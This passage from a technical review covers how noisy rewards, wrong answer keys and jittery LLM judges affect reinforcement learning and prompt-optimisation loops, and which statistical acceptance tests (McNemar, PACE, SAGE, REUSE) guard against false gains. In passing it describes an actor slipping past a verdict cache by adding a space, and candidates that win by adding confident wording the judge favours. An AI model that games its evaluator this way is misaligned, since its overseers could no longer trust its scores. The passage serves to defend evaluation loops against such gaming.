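The 72% is less impressive given another experiment in the same paper, in which Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining. Checking answers added only 5.6 points to the peak, and about a third of that gain remained when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed. Most of the improvement seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had, which even a very noisy reward can do.

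Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used GRPO to train models on short Python problems, with unit tests as the clean evaluator. When they inverted the results of whole groups, Qwen3 8B's average score at two late checkpoints stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 it scored with clean rewards at rates up to 20%, and fell by 2.0 points at 30%. The validation set was small, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost 3 points. At 40%, the share of problems solved in one attempt peaked at 75.6%, compared with 81.4% for the clean runs.

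Inverting the rewards for a whole group reverses the sign of all its advantages. If this happens with probability p, an advantage of A becomes (1 − p)A − pA, or (1 − 2p)A, on average. When p is 20%, 60% of the signal remains, although clipping makes this inexact.

Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions because they expected errors on single outputs to slow training with little effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite at a 10% error rate:

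| What they inverted | Best score, Qwen3 8B | Best score, GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All outputs in a group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| Single outputs | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Single test results | 85.4 | 87.5 |

The last two rows are based on only one or two runs per model, but ties are a plausible explanation. If all eight outputs are wrong, inverting the whole group makes all eight pass, so the scores remain tied and the weights don't change. But inverting only one verdict makes one wrong output look better than the other seven.

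*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for errors on single outputs. Flipping 10% of verdicts while training a model of about a billion parameters on GSM8K caused no measurable loss in two runs. The same noise removed 43% of the attainable gain from selecting outputs by score. Training averaged over 20,480 verdicts (80 steps, each with 32 groups of eight outputs), while a selection can depend on a single one.

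Other runs did worse. *VIMPO* (2026) flipped 25% of rewards and got lower accuracy with both GRPO and its own method, which reacts less directly to individual rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered El Mansouri and colleagues' results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the result with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points, so the training set-up caused part of the loss.

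### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang dispute the claim that training tolerates noise. They argue that random flips don't reflect practice well, because a deterministic program usually compares answers with a key, and the key may be wrong. They also re-checked a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from earlier research and removed 16.4% of it, mostly because those answers were correct.

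They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made up entirely of its own wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In their averaged results, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

A wrong answer key breaks the condition that f + g be below 1 for its question. Correct answers always fail, so g is 100%, and f is above zero whenever the model gives the wrong answer listed in the key. Training therefore rewards that wrong answer each time the question comes up. The average f + g over the dataset can still be well below 1 because most other keys are right.

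The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answer keys were wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. Lv and colleagues call this robustness because they compare the loss with a total gain of about 70 points, while Zhu and Kang compare noisy training with clean training and call the loss destructive. The comparison with clean training is more useful for someone choosing an evaluator, because the alternative is a better evaluator rather than an untrained model.

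Zhu and Kang also tested naturally occurring errors. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples instead of the corrected ones. This test is stronger evidence of what happens in practice than tests with random flips, although an error rate of 62% is unusually high.

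### Differences between models and benchmarks

Tolerance for noise also depends on what the model can already do. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although f + g was only 0.6. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. Some Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but generalised poorly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that tolerance depended on how well the model's abilities matched the task before training.

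Gupta and Joshi describe how purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the gain must have another source. Researchers have proposed that clipping reinforces the model's existing behaviour, that strong models benefit from almost any training, or that this model had memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems and didn't carry over to other model families.

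If a noisy reward works well with Qwen on an old mathematics benchmark, that is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### LLM judges as the source of reward

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with LLM judges, which read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge gave a best score of 87.1, and training with a 4-billion-parameter judge gave 70.4, compared with 90.0 for the real tests and 48.7 before training. Each judge was used in only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the model clearly scored much lower with the smaller judge.

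Cai and colleagues compared an LLM judge with a program that checked final answers. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Program as reward | LLM judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

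The judge was worse for every model and left Llama below its starting point. Random errors with f + g below 1 should have slowed training but not made the model worse, so the pattern of the judge's errors probably mattered.

Other results also suggest a threshold in judge quality, but at different accuracies. Lv and colleagues trained on open-ended questions with reward models, which are language models adapted to output a score. Training with a 75%-accurate reward model worked almost as well as with an 85%-accurate one, but a 65%-accurate one gave much worse results. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The two studies used different tasks and definitions of accuracy, so neither study establishes a safe minimum accuracy.

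Like the experiments on selection, these runs don't isolate the effect of jitter.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows f and g, it can remove the average distortion from the rewards. Cai and colleagues' backward correction replaces each reward R with

(R − f) / (1 − f − g)

With f at 10% and g at 20%, the reward for a pass becomes 1.29 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.14. Good outputs then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect evaluator. Individual rewards can still be wrong, and the errors grow as f + g approaches 1. When f + g is 0.9, a wrong verdict changes the reward by 10 instead of 1.

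GRPO would cancel this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any rescaling of the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the weight update.

Their forward correction needs only g. It weights each pass by g and each fail by g − 1 (0.2 and −0.8 in the example). Good outputs then get an average weight of zero and bad ones −0.7, so on average training only makes bad outputs less likely. Cai and colleagues estimated g during training by sending a random sample of the program's rejections to a small LLM judge.

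With the program's natural errors, the forward correction improved average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected program. The gain was much larger in a test where f was 20% and g was 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though f + g never exceeded 65%. The backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. Some of this gain may have come from the changed weight update itself, since Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively changing the learning rate.

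The forward correction failed when answer keys were wrong. With half the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the correction the true error rates, but it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. On the original BIRD examples, models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data. A single average rate can't repair errors that affect every correct answer on some questions and none on others.

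*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) reweights advantages according to an assumed error rate. With an assumed rate of 10%, a Qwen model's accuracy rose from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51 to 52%. A higher assumed rate made early progress slower but steadier.

Another approach is to keep some trustworthy rewards. *MemReward* (2026) predicted 80% of its rewards with a separate model and used true rewards for the rest. It then flipped the predicted rewards at rates of up to 90% and left the true ones unchanged. The paper attributes the tolerance it observed for flipped rewards to the true rewards and to comparing outputs within groups of eight.

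## Making the evaluator's scores steadier

The most direct way to reduce jitter is to score each output several times and combine the scores. Other methods change what the judge sees or how it has to answer. Some methods only make the judge give the same verdict each time, which improves every measurement of stability but leaves just as many verdicts wrong.

### Averaging several scores

Suppose the error in a single score has a variance of σ² across outputs, and the errors in any two scores of the same output have a correlation of ρ. The error in the mean of m scores then has a variance of

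σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Averaging more scores shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². With σ at 1 point and ρ at 0.4, the typical error falls from 1 point with one score to 0.72 with five, and it stays above 0.63 however many scores are averaged. If the errors were independent (ρ = 0), five scores would reduce it to 0.45.

When one judge does all the scoring, this floor comes from the part of its bias that differs between outputs. A constant offset doesn't affect the variance, and correcting it requires outside information, such as the human-labelled calibration set that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses to adjust a judge's results.

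In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of averaging repeated scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission, the task in the GTOC 12 trajectory design competition, five times each on 26 true/false criteria. The reliability (ICC) was 0.748 for a single scoring and 0.937 for the mean of five.

If a single score has a reliability of R, the mean of m scores has a reliability of mR/(1 + (m − 1)R). A single-score reliability of 0.748 therefore gives 0.937 for the mean of five scores. The 0.748 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87.

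Scoring five times makes Gemini 2.5 Pro's results consistent, but it doesn't bring them closer to other judges' scores. In a second test, four models each judged ten plans from every model, including its own. Gemini 3 Pro gave o3's plans an average of 20.7 out of 26, while GPT-5 gave them 13.2. Two judges ranked o3's plans first and the other two ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's first, although Del Campo and colleagues conclude that relative performance was stable across judges.

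### Voting on a verdict

For pass/fail verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. If each verdict is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If a single judge call is wrong 10% of the time and errors are independent across calls, a majority vote of three calls is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors but takes three or five judge calls per evaluation instead of one.

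These figures assume that the judge has the same 10% chance of being wrong on every output. If the judge instead guesses on one output in five and is right on the rest, a majority vote of any size is still wrong on half of the outputs where it guesses, so the error rate stays at 10%. On outputs where the judge is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised that to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. Three would have reached about 95% if every question had been equally hard. On the half of the questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 were not enough for 95%. The 29 questions compared answers of deliberately similar quality and both judges were small OpenAI models, so other loops may need fewer votes. These percentages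 measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong.

A majority vote guards equally against false acceptances and false rejections. In a loop that can retry, false acceptances are usually the greater risk, and a unanimous vote guards against them more strictly. If a bad output passes one scoring with probability f and a good one with probability t, they pass all m independent scorings with probabilities fᵐ and tᵐ. With f at 10%, t at 90% and four scorings, 1 in 10,000 bad outputs passes, as do 66% of good ones.

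In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) used this rule to train an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. A judge model examined the screenshots from each run four times, and the agent earned a reward only if all four verdicts were "success". On runs that people had labelled by hand, requiring four success verdicts instead of one raised the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded from 53.7% to 61.5%, but lowered the share of successful runs that the judge accepted from 61.7% to 51.1%. The judge therefore made about 40% fewer false acceptances and 17% fewer correct ones.

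That is far from the theoretical result. If its verdicts had been independent, the judge would have accepted only 14% of the successful runs (0.617⁴), so it must have repeated most of its verdicts, right and wrong. More than a third of the rewards were still false. Agents trained with the unanimous vote solved 27.2% of the test tasks, against 25.6% for a single verdict. The 1.6-point gain fits Yang and colleagues' view that false acceptances do more harm in training, but it is weak evidence because scores on the full benchmark varied by about a point between test runs.

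Hiding the agent's comments on its own work from the judge helped slightly more and required no extra calls. It raised the share of accepted runs that were real successes from 44.3% to 53.7%.

### Using several judges

Different judges might make different mistakes, which would lower ρ. The formula for averaging can be rewritten to show how many independent votes a panel of m judges is worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

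Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between judges' errors using nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6.

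The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. But a team without labelled data doesn't know in advance which judge is best.

Panels look much better in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), which analysed the sources of variation in a safety benchmark where judges decide whether a response is safe. Three terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five prompts and eight repeats cost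 120 times as much as a single judge and prompt, and cut the error by only another 5%.

Messing estimates how much the result would change with different judges and prompts, and averaging over more of them reduces that variation. Kohli measures whether the panel is right. A mistake shared by all nine judges doesn't make them disagree, so it doesn't show up in Messing's variance.

If a loop does use several judges, it should give each the same share of the work. *CyclicJudge* assigns judges in a fixed rotation, which makes their offsets count equally in every total and needs no additional calls. On MT-Bench, with five judge calls per test conversation, this lowered the variance of the benchmark score by about 27–40% compared with picking a judge at random for each call.

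### More repeats or more test items

A loop that compares versions of an agent needs an accurate average over many test items, and it can spend its judge calls on re-scoring old items or on scoring new ones. With n items and m scorings of each, the variance of the average score is

(σ²_item + σ²_jitter/m) / n

where σ²_item is the variance between items, including chance variation in the actor's answers. The table shows three ways to spend 200 judge calls, with invented variances of 0.16 between items and 0.05 from jitter.

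| Items | Scorings of each | Variance from items | Variance from jitter | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 0.0040 | 0.00025 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00025 | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 0.0008 | 0.00025 | 3.2 points |

The jitter contributes the same amount in every row because its variance depends only on the total number of calls. New items therefore average out the jitter just as well as repeats do, and they also reduce the variance from differences between items. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for a more complicated design. In that design, one component of the call noise stays constant at a fixed budget, but a second component, quadratic in the noise, shrinks with repeats.

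In Messing's experiment on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls for new questions first and for reworded prompts once the questions ran out. An answer key marked the responses, so the repeats averaged out variation in the model's answers, not a judge's jitter. Del Campo and colleagues also favored more items over repeats, scoring 100 plans per model once each even though five scorings were more reliable.

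However, a new item uses more tokens than a judge call because the actor has to do the task first. Wahi recorded about 45 million evaluation tokens in one optimization run on a 100-case suite, or 450,000 per case. That is far more than a judge normally needs for one verdict, so the agent probably used most of them doing the tasks. Diagnosing the failures, drafting the edit and grading it took about 15,000 tokens in total.

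If an actor run costs c times as much as a judge call, the best number of scorings per item is

m = √(c × σ²_jitter / σ²_item)

For c = 20 and the variances in the table, m is 2.5. With the resources needed to score 200 items once, a loop could score about 183 items three times each, but this would reduce the standard error only from 3.2 to 3.1 points.

Repeats are worth more when a loop compares two versions on the same items, because much of the variance between items cancels while the jitter in both scores remains. The variance of the measured difference is

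(σ²_diff + 2σ²_jitter/m) / n

where σ²_diff is the variance of the true difference between the two versions' results from item to item. For two equally good versions whose results differ on 10% of items, σ²_diff is 0.10, so with one scoring each, jitter causes half of the total variance. On 40 items, going from one scoring to five reduces the standard error of the difference from 7.1 to 5.5 points. The same change would reduce the standard error of a single version's score only from 7.2 to 6.5. Using 200 items once each is still better, at 3.2 points. But if the actor costs 20 times as much as the judge, the best m rises to between four and five, and for the price of those 200 items, the error falls to 2.7.

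Many teams have no more items to add. A suite like Wahi's, with 17 labelled contract clauses, can grow only if a reviewer labels more clauses. Until then, the only use for more judge calls is to re-score the existing ones.

### Putting the repeats where they help

A retry loop needs a reliable score for one particular output, so it can't average over others. Some outputs need many more scorings than others. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) first score every output a few times to estimate the variance of its scores. Each further call then goes to the output with the largest variance divided by the number of scorings so far. If two outputs have jitter variances of 0.01 and 0.25, the second gets 25 times as many calls.

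In their experiments, the method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many calls. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends the idea to several judges with different prices and noise levels. Saha and colleagues define the true score as the judge's long-run average, so their guarantee covers jitter but not bias.

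In a loop with a pass mark, the extra scorings should go to outputs just above and just below the mark. Re-scoring only the rejected outputs takes fewer evaluator calls, but it gives bad outputs more chances to pass and can't catch false acceptances.

### Keeping the judge and its prompt fixed

Scoring the same output repeatedly in one afternoon doesn't show whether the judge will score it differently next week. Scale AI, which builds and evaluates agents for businesses, reports that results from the same chatbot test varied by as much as 10–15% from day to day. It attributes this to batching and to changes behind the providers' interfaces.

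Pinning a dated version of the model prevents some of these changes, but the prompt needs to stay fixed too. Yagubyan wrote two judge prompts with the same meaning and tested them on ten questions with two judges. The preferred answer differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of those differences were probably chance, but even a cosmetic edit to the judge prompt between scoring the incumbent and the candidate changes the evaluator.

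Pinning the evaluator's version has almost no downside until the provider withdraws that version. The stored scores then come from an evaluator that is no longer available, so the loop has to re-score its incumbent with the new one before it compares anything. Re-scoring a few dozen saved outputs every week also helps. The outputs never change, so a shift in their average score beyond the usual jitter means that the evaluator has changed.

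A team that runs its own judge can get identical answers to identical inputs by combining batch-invariant inference with temperature 0 or a fixed seed, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. Users of a hosted judge have to average several scores instead. Scale AI uses three judges with differently worded prompts and reports that this cut the variance of its results by at least half. Averaging three independent scores from a single prompt would cut it by two thirds, and Scale AI doesn't compare the two methods, so the different wording may not have helped.

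### Why a repeatable score can still be a lucky one

The easiest way to make scores perfectly repeatable is to cache the first verdict on each output and reuse it whenever that output recurs. Like a fixed seed, however, a cache turns jitter into bias. If the judge passes a certain bad output 30% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the loop stores a false acceptance permanently. Over many such outputs, the false acceptance rate is still 30%, but re-scoring no longer reveals the problem.

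A cache helps against an actor that resubmits unchanged work. Scoring the same output afresh five times would give it an 83% chance of passing at least once, while the cache keeps that chance at 30%. If the cache matches only exact text, however, the actor can get around it by adding a space.

Temperature 0 has a similar effect. Messing notes that it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. The judge with a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "8" averages 7.4 over many draws at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it gives 7, as does a judge that assigns all its probability to 7, so the score no longer distinguishes a close call from a clear one. The uncertainty can still affect the score, because a trivial rewording of the output may tip the judge to 8, and the loop will then record a one-point improvement.

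A cache is more useful if it stores the mean and spread of several scores sampled at an ordinary temperature. Measuring jitter requires bypassing the cache.

### Both orders, simpler questions and an "undecided" verdict

If a judge prefers one position, shuffling the two answers merely turns that preference into jitter. Comparing them in both orders, and declaring a winner only if the same answer wins twice, turns it into a tie instead. This takes twice as many judge calls, and some judges will produce a lot of ties. Qwen 3 8B, which has a position flip rate of 36.7% on JudgeBench, would leave more than a third of the comparisons undecided.

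The rule doesn't remove ordinary jitter. If the judge picks at random, the candidate still wins both comparisons a quarter of the time, so close comparisons need several runs in each order. The rule also doesn't correct for preferences that don't depend on order, such as a preference for longer answers.

Simpler questions can also reduce jitter, because a yes/no answer usually stays the same when a score out of 10 would shift slightly. But the coarser scale also hides real improvements, and an output near the boundary can flip between yes and no, which is a bigger change than a slight shift in score. Coarse scales are therefore better for deciding whether to retry than for finding small gains.

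*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion and treats large swings between repeated scores as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. Adding up many yes/no answers averages out their separate errors, but requiring every answer to be "yes" compounds these errors, as in a long test suite. Splitting up the score also doesn't eliminate jitter, since the GTOC 12 judge had a reliability of 0.748 with 26 true/false criteria.

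*The Stability Trap* (2026) found that judges checking whether a text followed instructions could give stable yes/no verdicts but unstable explanations. On tasks such as counting words, only about 19% of the reasoning was stable. If a loop passes these explanations to the actor, the actor will get different complaints about the same draft. The paper recommends using code to check anything it can verify.

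Finally, a loop can leave split votes undecided. With five votes, it could accept an output on four or five passes, reject it on none or one, and call the rest "undecided". An output with a 50% chance of passing each vote is then undecided 62.5% of the time and accepted 19% of the time, whereas a simple majority would accept it 50% of the time. A bad output with a 10% chance of passing each vote is accepted in fewer than one case in 2,000. About 8% of these bad outputs also end up undecided, as do about 8% of good outputs with a 90% chance of passing each vote.

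The loop then needs a fixed rule for undecided outputs, such as keeping the incumbent or asking a person. If it votes again until it gets a decision, it is back to re-scoring until something passes. The main drawback of asking a person is the time it takes, which could be substantial. Yagubyan suggests marking a question "uncertain" when a judge disagrees with its own majority more than 20% of the time, and each judge did so on 8 of the 29 questions. The person also never sees the errors that judges share. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

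### Asking for the reasons before the score

Wahi tried to improve a judge by changing its instructions. The judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its scores with reference scores over six rounds. The counts in the table were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
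| 2 | stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | score caps for a common leak in frontend code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
| 6 | reasons before the score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of work on the instructions did not help. In the sixth round, Wahi left the rubric alone and changed only the order of the answer, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. A plausible explanation is that a model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the score can justify it but not influence it. Wahi concludes that a fixed output order works where instructions fail, because the model can't ignore it.

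The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gain is five directories over round 5 and only three over the original prompt. Even if the new order lost none of the earlier matches, five changes would by chance all go the same way one time in 16. Wahi ran each round once, with models from a single family.

The reference scores are another weakness, since a model produced 39 of the 54. Engineers produced the other 15, which Wahi had used to tune the prompt. The final prompt agreed with the engineers on 80% of those 15, which leaves about 41% agreement on the model's 39. Either the prompt fit the 15 too closely, or the model's labels differed from what engineers would have given.

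The experiment measured accuracy rather than jitter, since the judge never scored the same directory twice with the same prompt. Writing the reasons first could increase jitter, because random variation in the reasons can affect the score. A team that adopts this order can check by having the judge score a few dozen saved outputs several times in each order.

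## Testing whether a gain is real before keeping it

The simplest check is a null test. The loop's owner runs the incumbent on the selection set twice without changing anything and treats the second run as if it came from a candidate. Any gain is noise. If an unchanged agent often gains two cases on a 17-case suite, a two-case gain after an edit is not yet evidence that the edit helped.

### What an unchanged model appears to learn

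Xu and colleagues built their audit of self-training around null tests, in which they evaluated an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B the same way as the trained copies. With one answer per problem, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 of 200 problems and lose 9. They then collected 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as newly solved only if at least 59% of the answers were right, and as lost only if fewer than 41% were. On this measure, the untrained model learned nothing and lost one problem.

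A null test also revealed a flaw in a popular measure of new abilities, which counts the problems that the original model never solved in many attempts and the trained model solved at least once. The untrained model missed 25 problems from the AIME mathematics competition in its first 128 attempts at each, then solved 7 of them in another 128 attempts. The measure would count those 7 as newly solved even though no training had taken place. The model solved each of them only once, so requiring two right answers would seem to fix the measure.

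Xu and colleagues found that the stricter rule still reports new abilities when the model hasn't changed. Each of their training runs began with an evaluation of the untrained model, so they already had 11 such evaluations, which they could compare in 110 ordered pairs. Across all the pairs, the rule reported new abilities on 5.8% of the unsolved problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair. One form of self-training scored 4.8% by the same rule. This is no better than the untrained model's average, although it would look like progress if the null rate were zero, as the first comparison suggested.

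Their solution was to pool all 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem and test each problem's final result against it, correcting for testing many problems. The test showed no improvement in evaluations of the untrained model that they had left out of the baseline. Of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, the test showed improvement on 8 to 11 after training on a stronger model's answers, and on 0 to 2 after three kinds of self-training.

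The same idea works for a prompt loop. Its owner can run the unchanged starting prompt several times and look at the spread of the apparent gains between runs. One such run is too few, because it is as noisy as the measurement it is supposed to check.

### Comparing two versions item by item

A null test shows how large a lucky gain can be in general. To judge a particular candidate, the loop can use a paired comparison with the incumbent, which counts only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Such an item is a win if the candidate gets it right and a loss if the incumbent does. If the two versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely.

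The exact McNemar test calculates the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many wins as the candidate did. The candidate passes if this probability is below a limit such as 5%. Five wins and no losses pass, with a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. The earlier candidate with three wins and one loss fails, because a fair coin does at least that well 31% of the time.

The test remains valid with a jittery judge, as long as the jitter affects both versions equally, because random errors then add wins and losses in equal numbers. But these errors make real gains harder to detect. If a candidate is truly 5 points better and the versions differ on 10% of items, it wins 75% of those items. With the earlier judge, which gets a random 5% of verdicts wrong, the candidate appears to win only 63% of the items where its verdicts differ from the other version's. A paired test also doesn't correct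 for bias. If the judge scores confident wording higher, a candidate that adds such wording will win more items, and the test will accept it.

### PACE: a test that can stop early

A McNemar test needs a fixed number of items. If the loop instead checked the result after every item and stopped at the first one below 5%, it would accept far more than 5% of useless candidates. PACE, ZayxShawn's replacement for the greedy rule, allows a check after every item. It treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate:

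1. The candidate starts with a wealth of 1.
2. The loop runs both versions on the next item. If both are right or both are wrong, the wealth stays the same.
3. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. The loop keeps the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20. If the items run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6 and 1.5⁷ is only 17.1. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins. The option to stop early therefore has a price:

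| Losses | Wins needed in a McNemar test at 5% | Wins needed in PACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |

With a threshold of 20, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of acceptance. The bets on such a candidate are fair at best, because 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, so the average wealth of these candidates can't exceed 1, no matter when the loop stops. If more than one in 20 of them reached a wealth of 20, they alone would push the average above 1.

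This guarantee covers one candidate that doesn't depend on the test items. ZayxShawn states that it doesn't extend to a whole run. If a loop tests 20 useless candidates, it may accept one on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 64%. Picking the best of four candidates before the test raises the limit on the chance of accepting a useless one in that round to almost 20%. The guarantee also fails if the proposer has seen the results on the test items and fitted the candidate to them.

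PACE can also fail to accept a real improvement. It needs at least eight items on which the versions differ, but two versions that differ on 10% of items will differ on only about four out of 40. Adding items doesn't always help, because a win followed by a loss leaves the wealth at 0.75 of what it was. A candidate must therefore win more than 63% of the differing items for its wealth to grow in the long run. One that wins 60% is better than the incumbent but has less than an even chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20. With a jittery judge, the 5-point improvement in the earlier example falls right at the 63% limit.

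To test whether PACE keeps real gains, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt and let the proposer remove it. In each of five runs per model, PACE kept that removal and nothing else. The greedy rule kept three or more changes per run on average, and 30 to 42% of them were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule 54, but the greedy results varied so much that the gap may be due to chance. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it can stop early. Stopping early didn't improve its decisions, since an ordinary fixed-size paired test matched its accuracy.

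Almost any test would detect gains this large. A 57-point improvement produces about 23 more wins than losses on 40 items. ZayxShawn also planted a milder harmful instruction, and removing it was worth about 18 points. In that case, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained all 18.

### SAGE: limiting what an edit may break

An edit with 12 wins and 11 losses raises the score by one item, so a greedy loop keeps it, even though it broke 11 tasks that the agent could already do. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, designed an acceptance rule to prevent this. It keeps an edit only if all three of these conditions hold:

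- The wins exceed λ times the losses, where λ is at least 1. With λ at 2, each broken task cancels two repaired ones.
- An exact test shows that the excess is unlikely to be luck. With λ at 1, this is the McNemar test. With λ at 2, the edit must show that it wins more than two thirds of the differing items, so even an unbroken run has to be eight wins long at the 5% level.
- The losses are no more than a set share of the items that the incumbent solves. If the incumbent solves 100 and the cap is 5%, six losses are enough to reject an edit, however many wins it has.

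Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on agents that edit their own instruction document, using four models and five benchmarks. SAGE produced a higher final score than the greedy rule in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing versions item by item accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test accounted for the other 2.5. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of office-document tasks, the share of solved items broken by accepted edits fell from 42.8% to zero.

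Twenty wins out of 20 is impressive, but Wang and colleagues report no error bars, and they tuned λ, the significance level and the cap on held-out data. They also report no null test. An agent that answers partly at random will fail some previously solved tasks on any re-run, so part of the 42.8% may be unrelated to the edits. As with PACE, the guarantee applies to a single comparison.

### REUSE: a guarantee for the whole run

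When a loop tests every candidate on the same items, later candidates depend on earlier results and so may be adapted to those particular items. Stricter tests alone don't solve this problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE that accounts for this adaptation. It guarantees that, with 95% probability, *every* change kept in the run is a real improvement.

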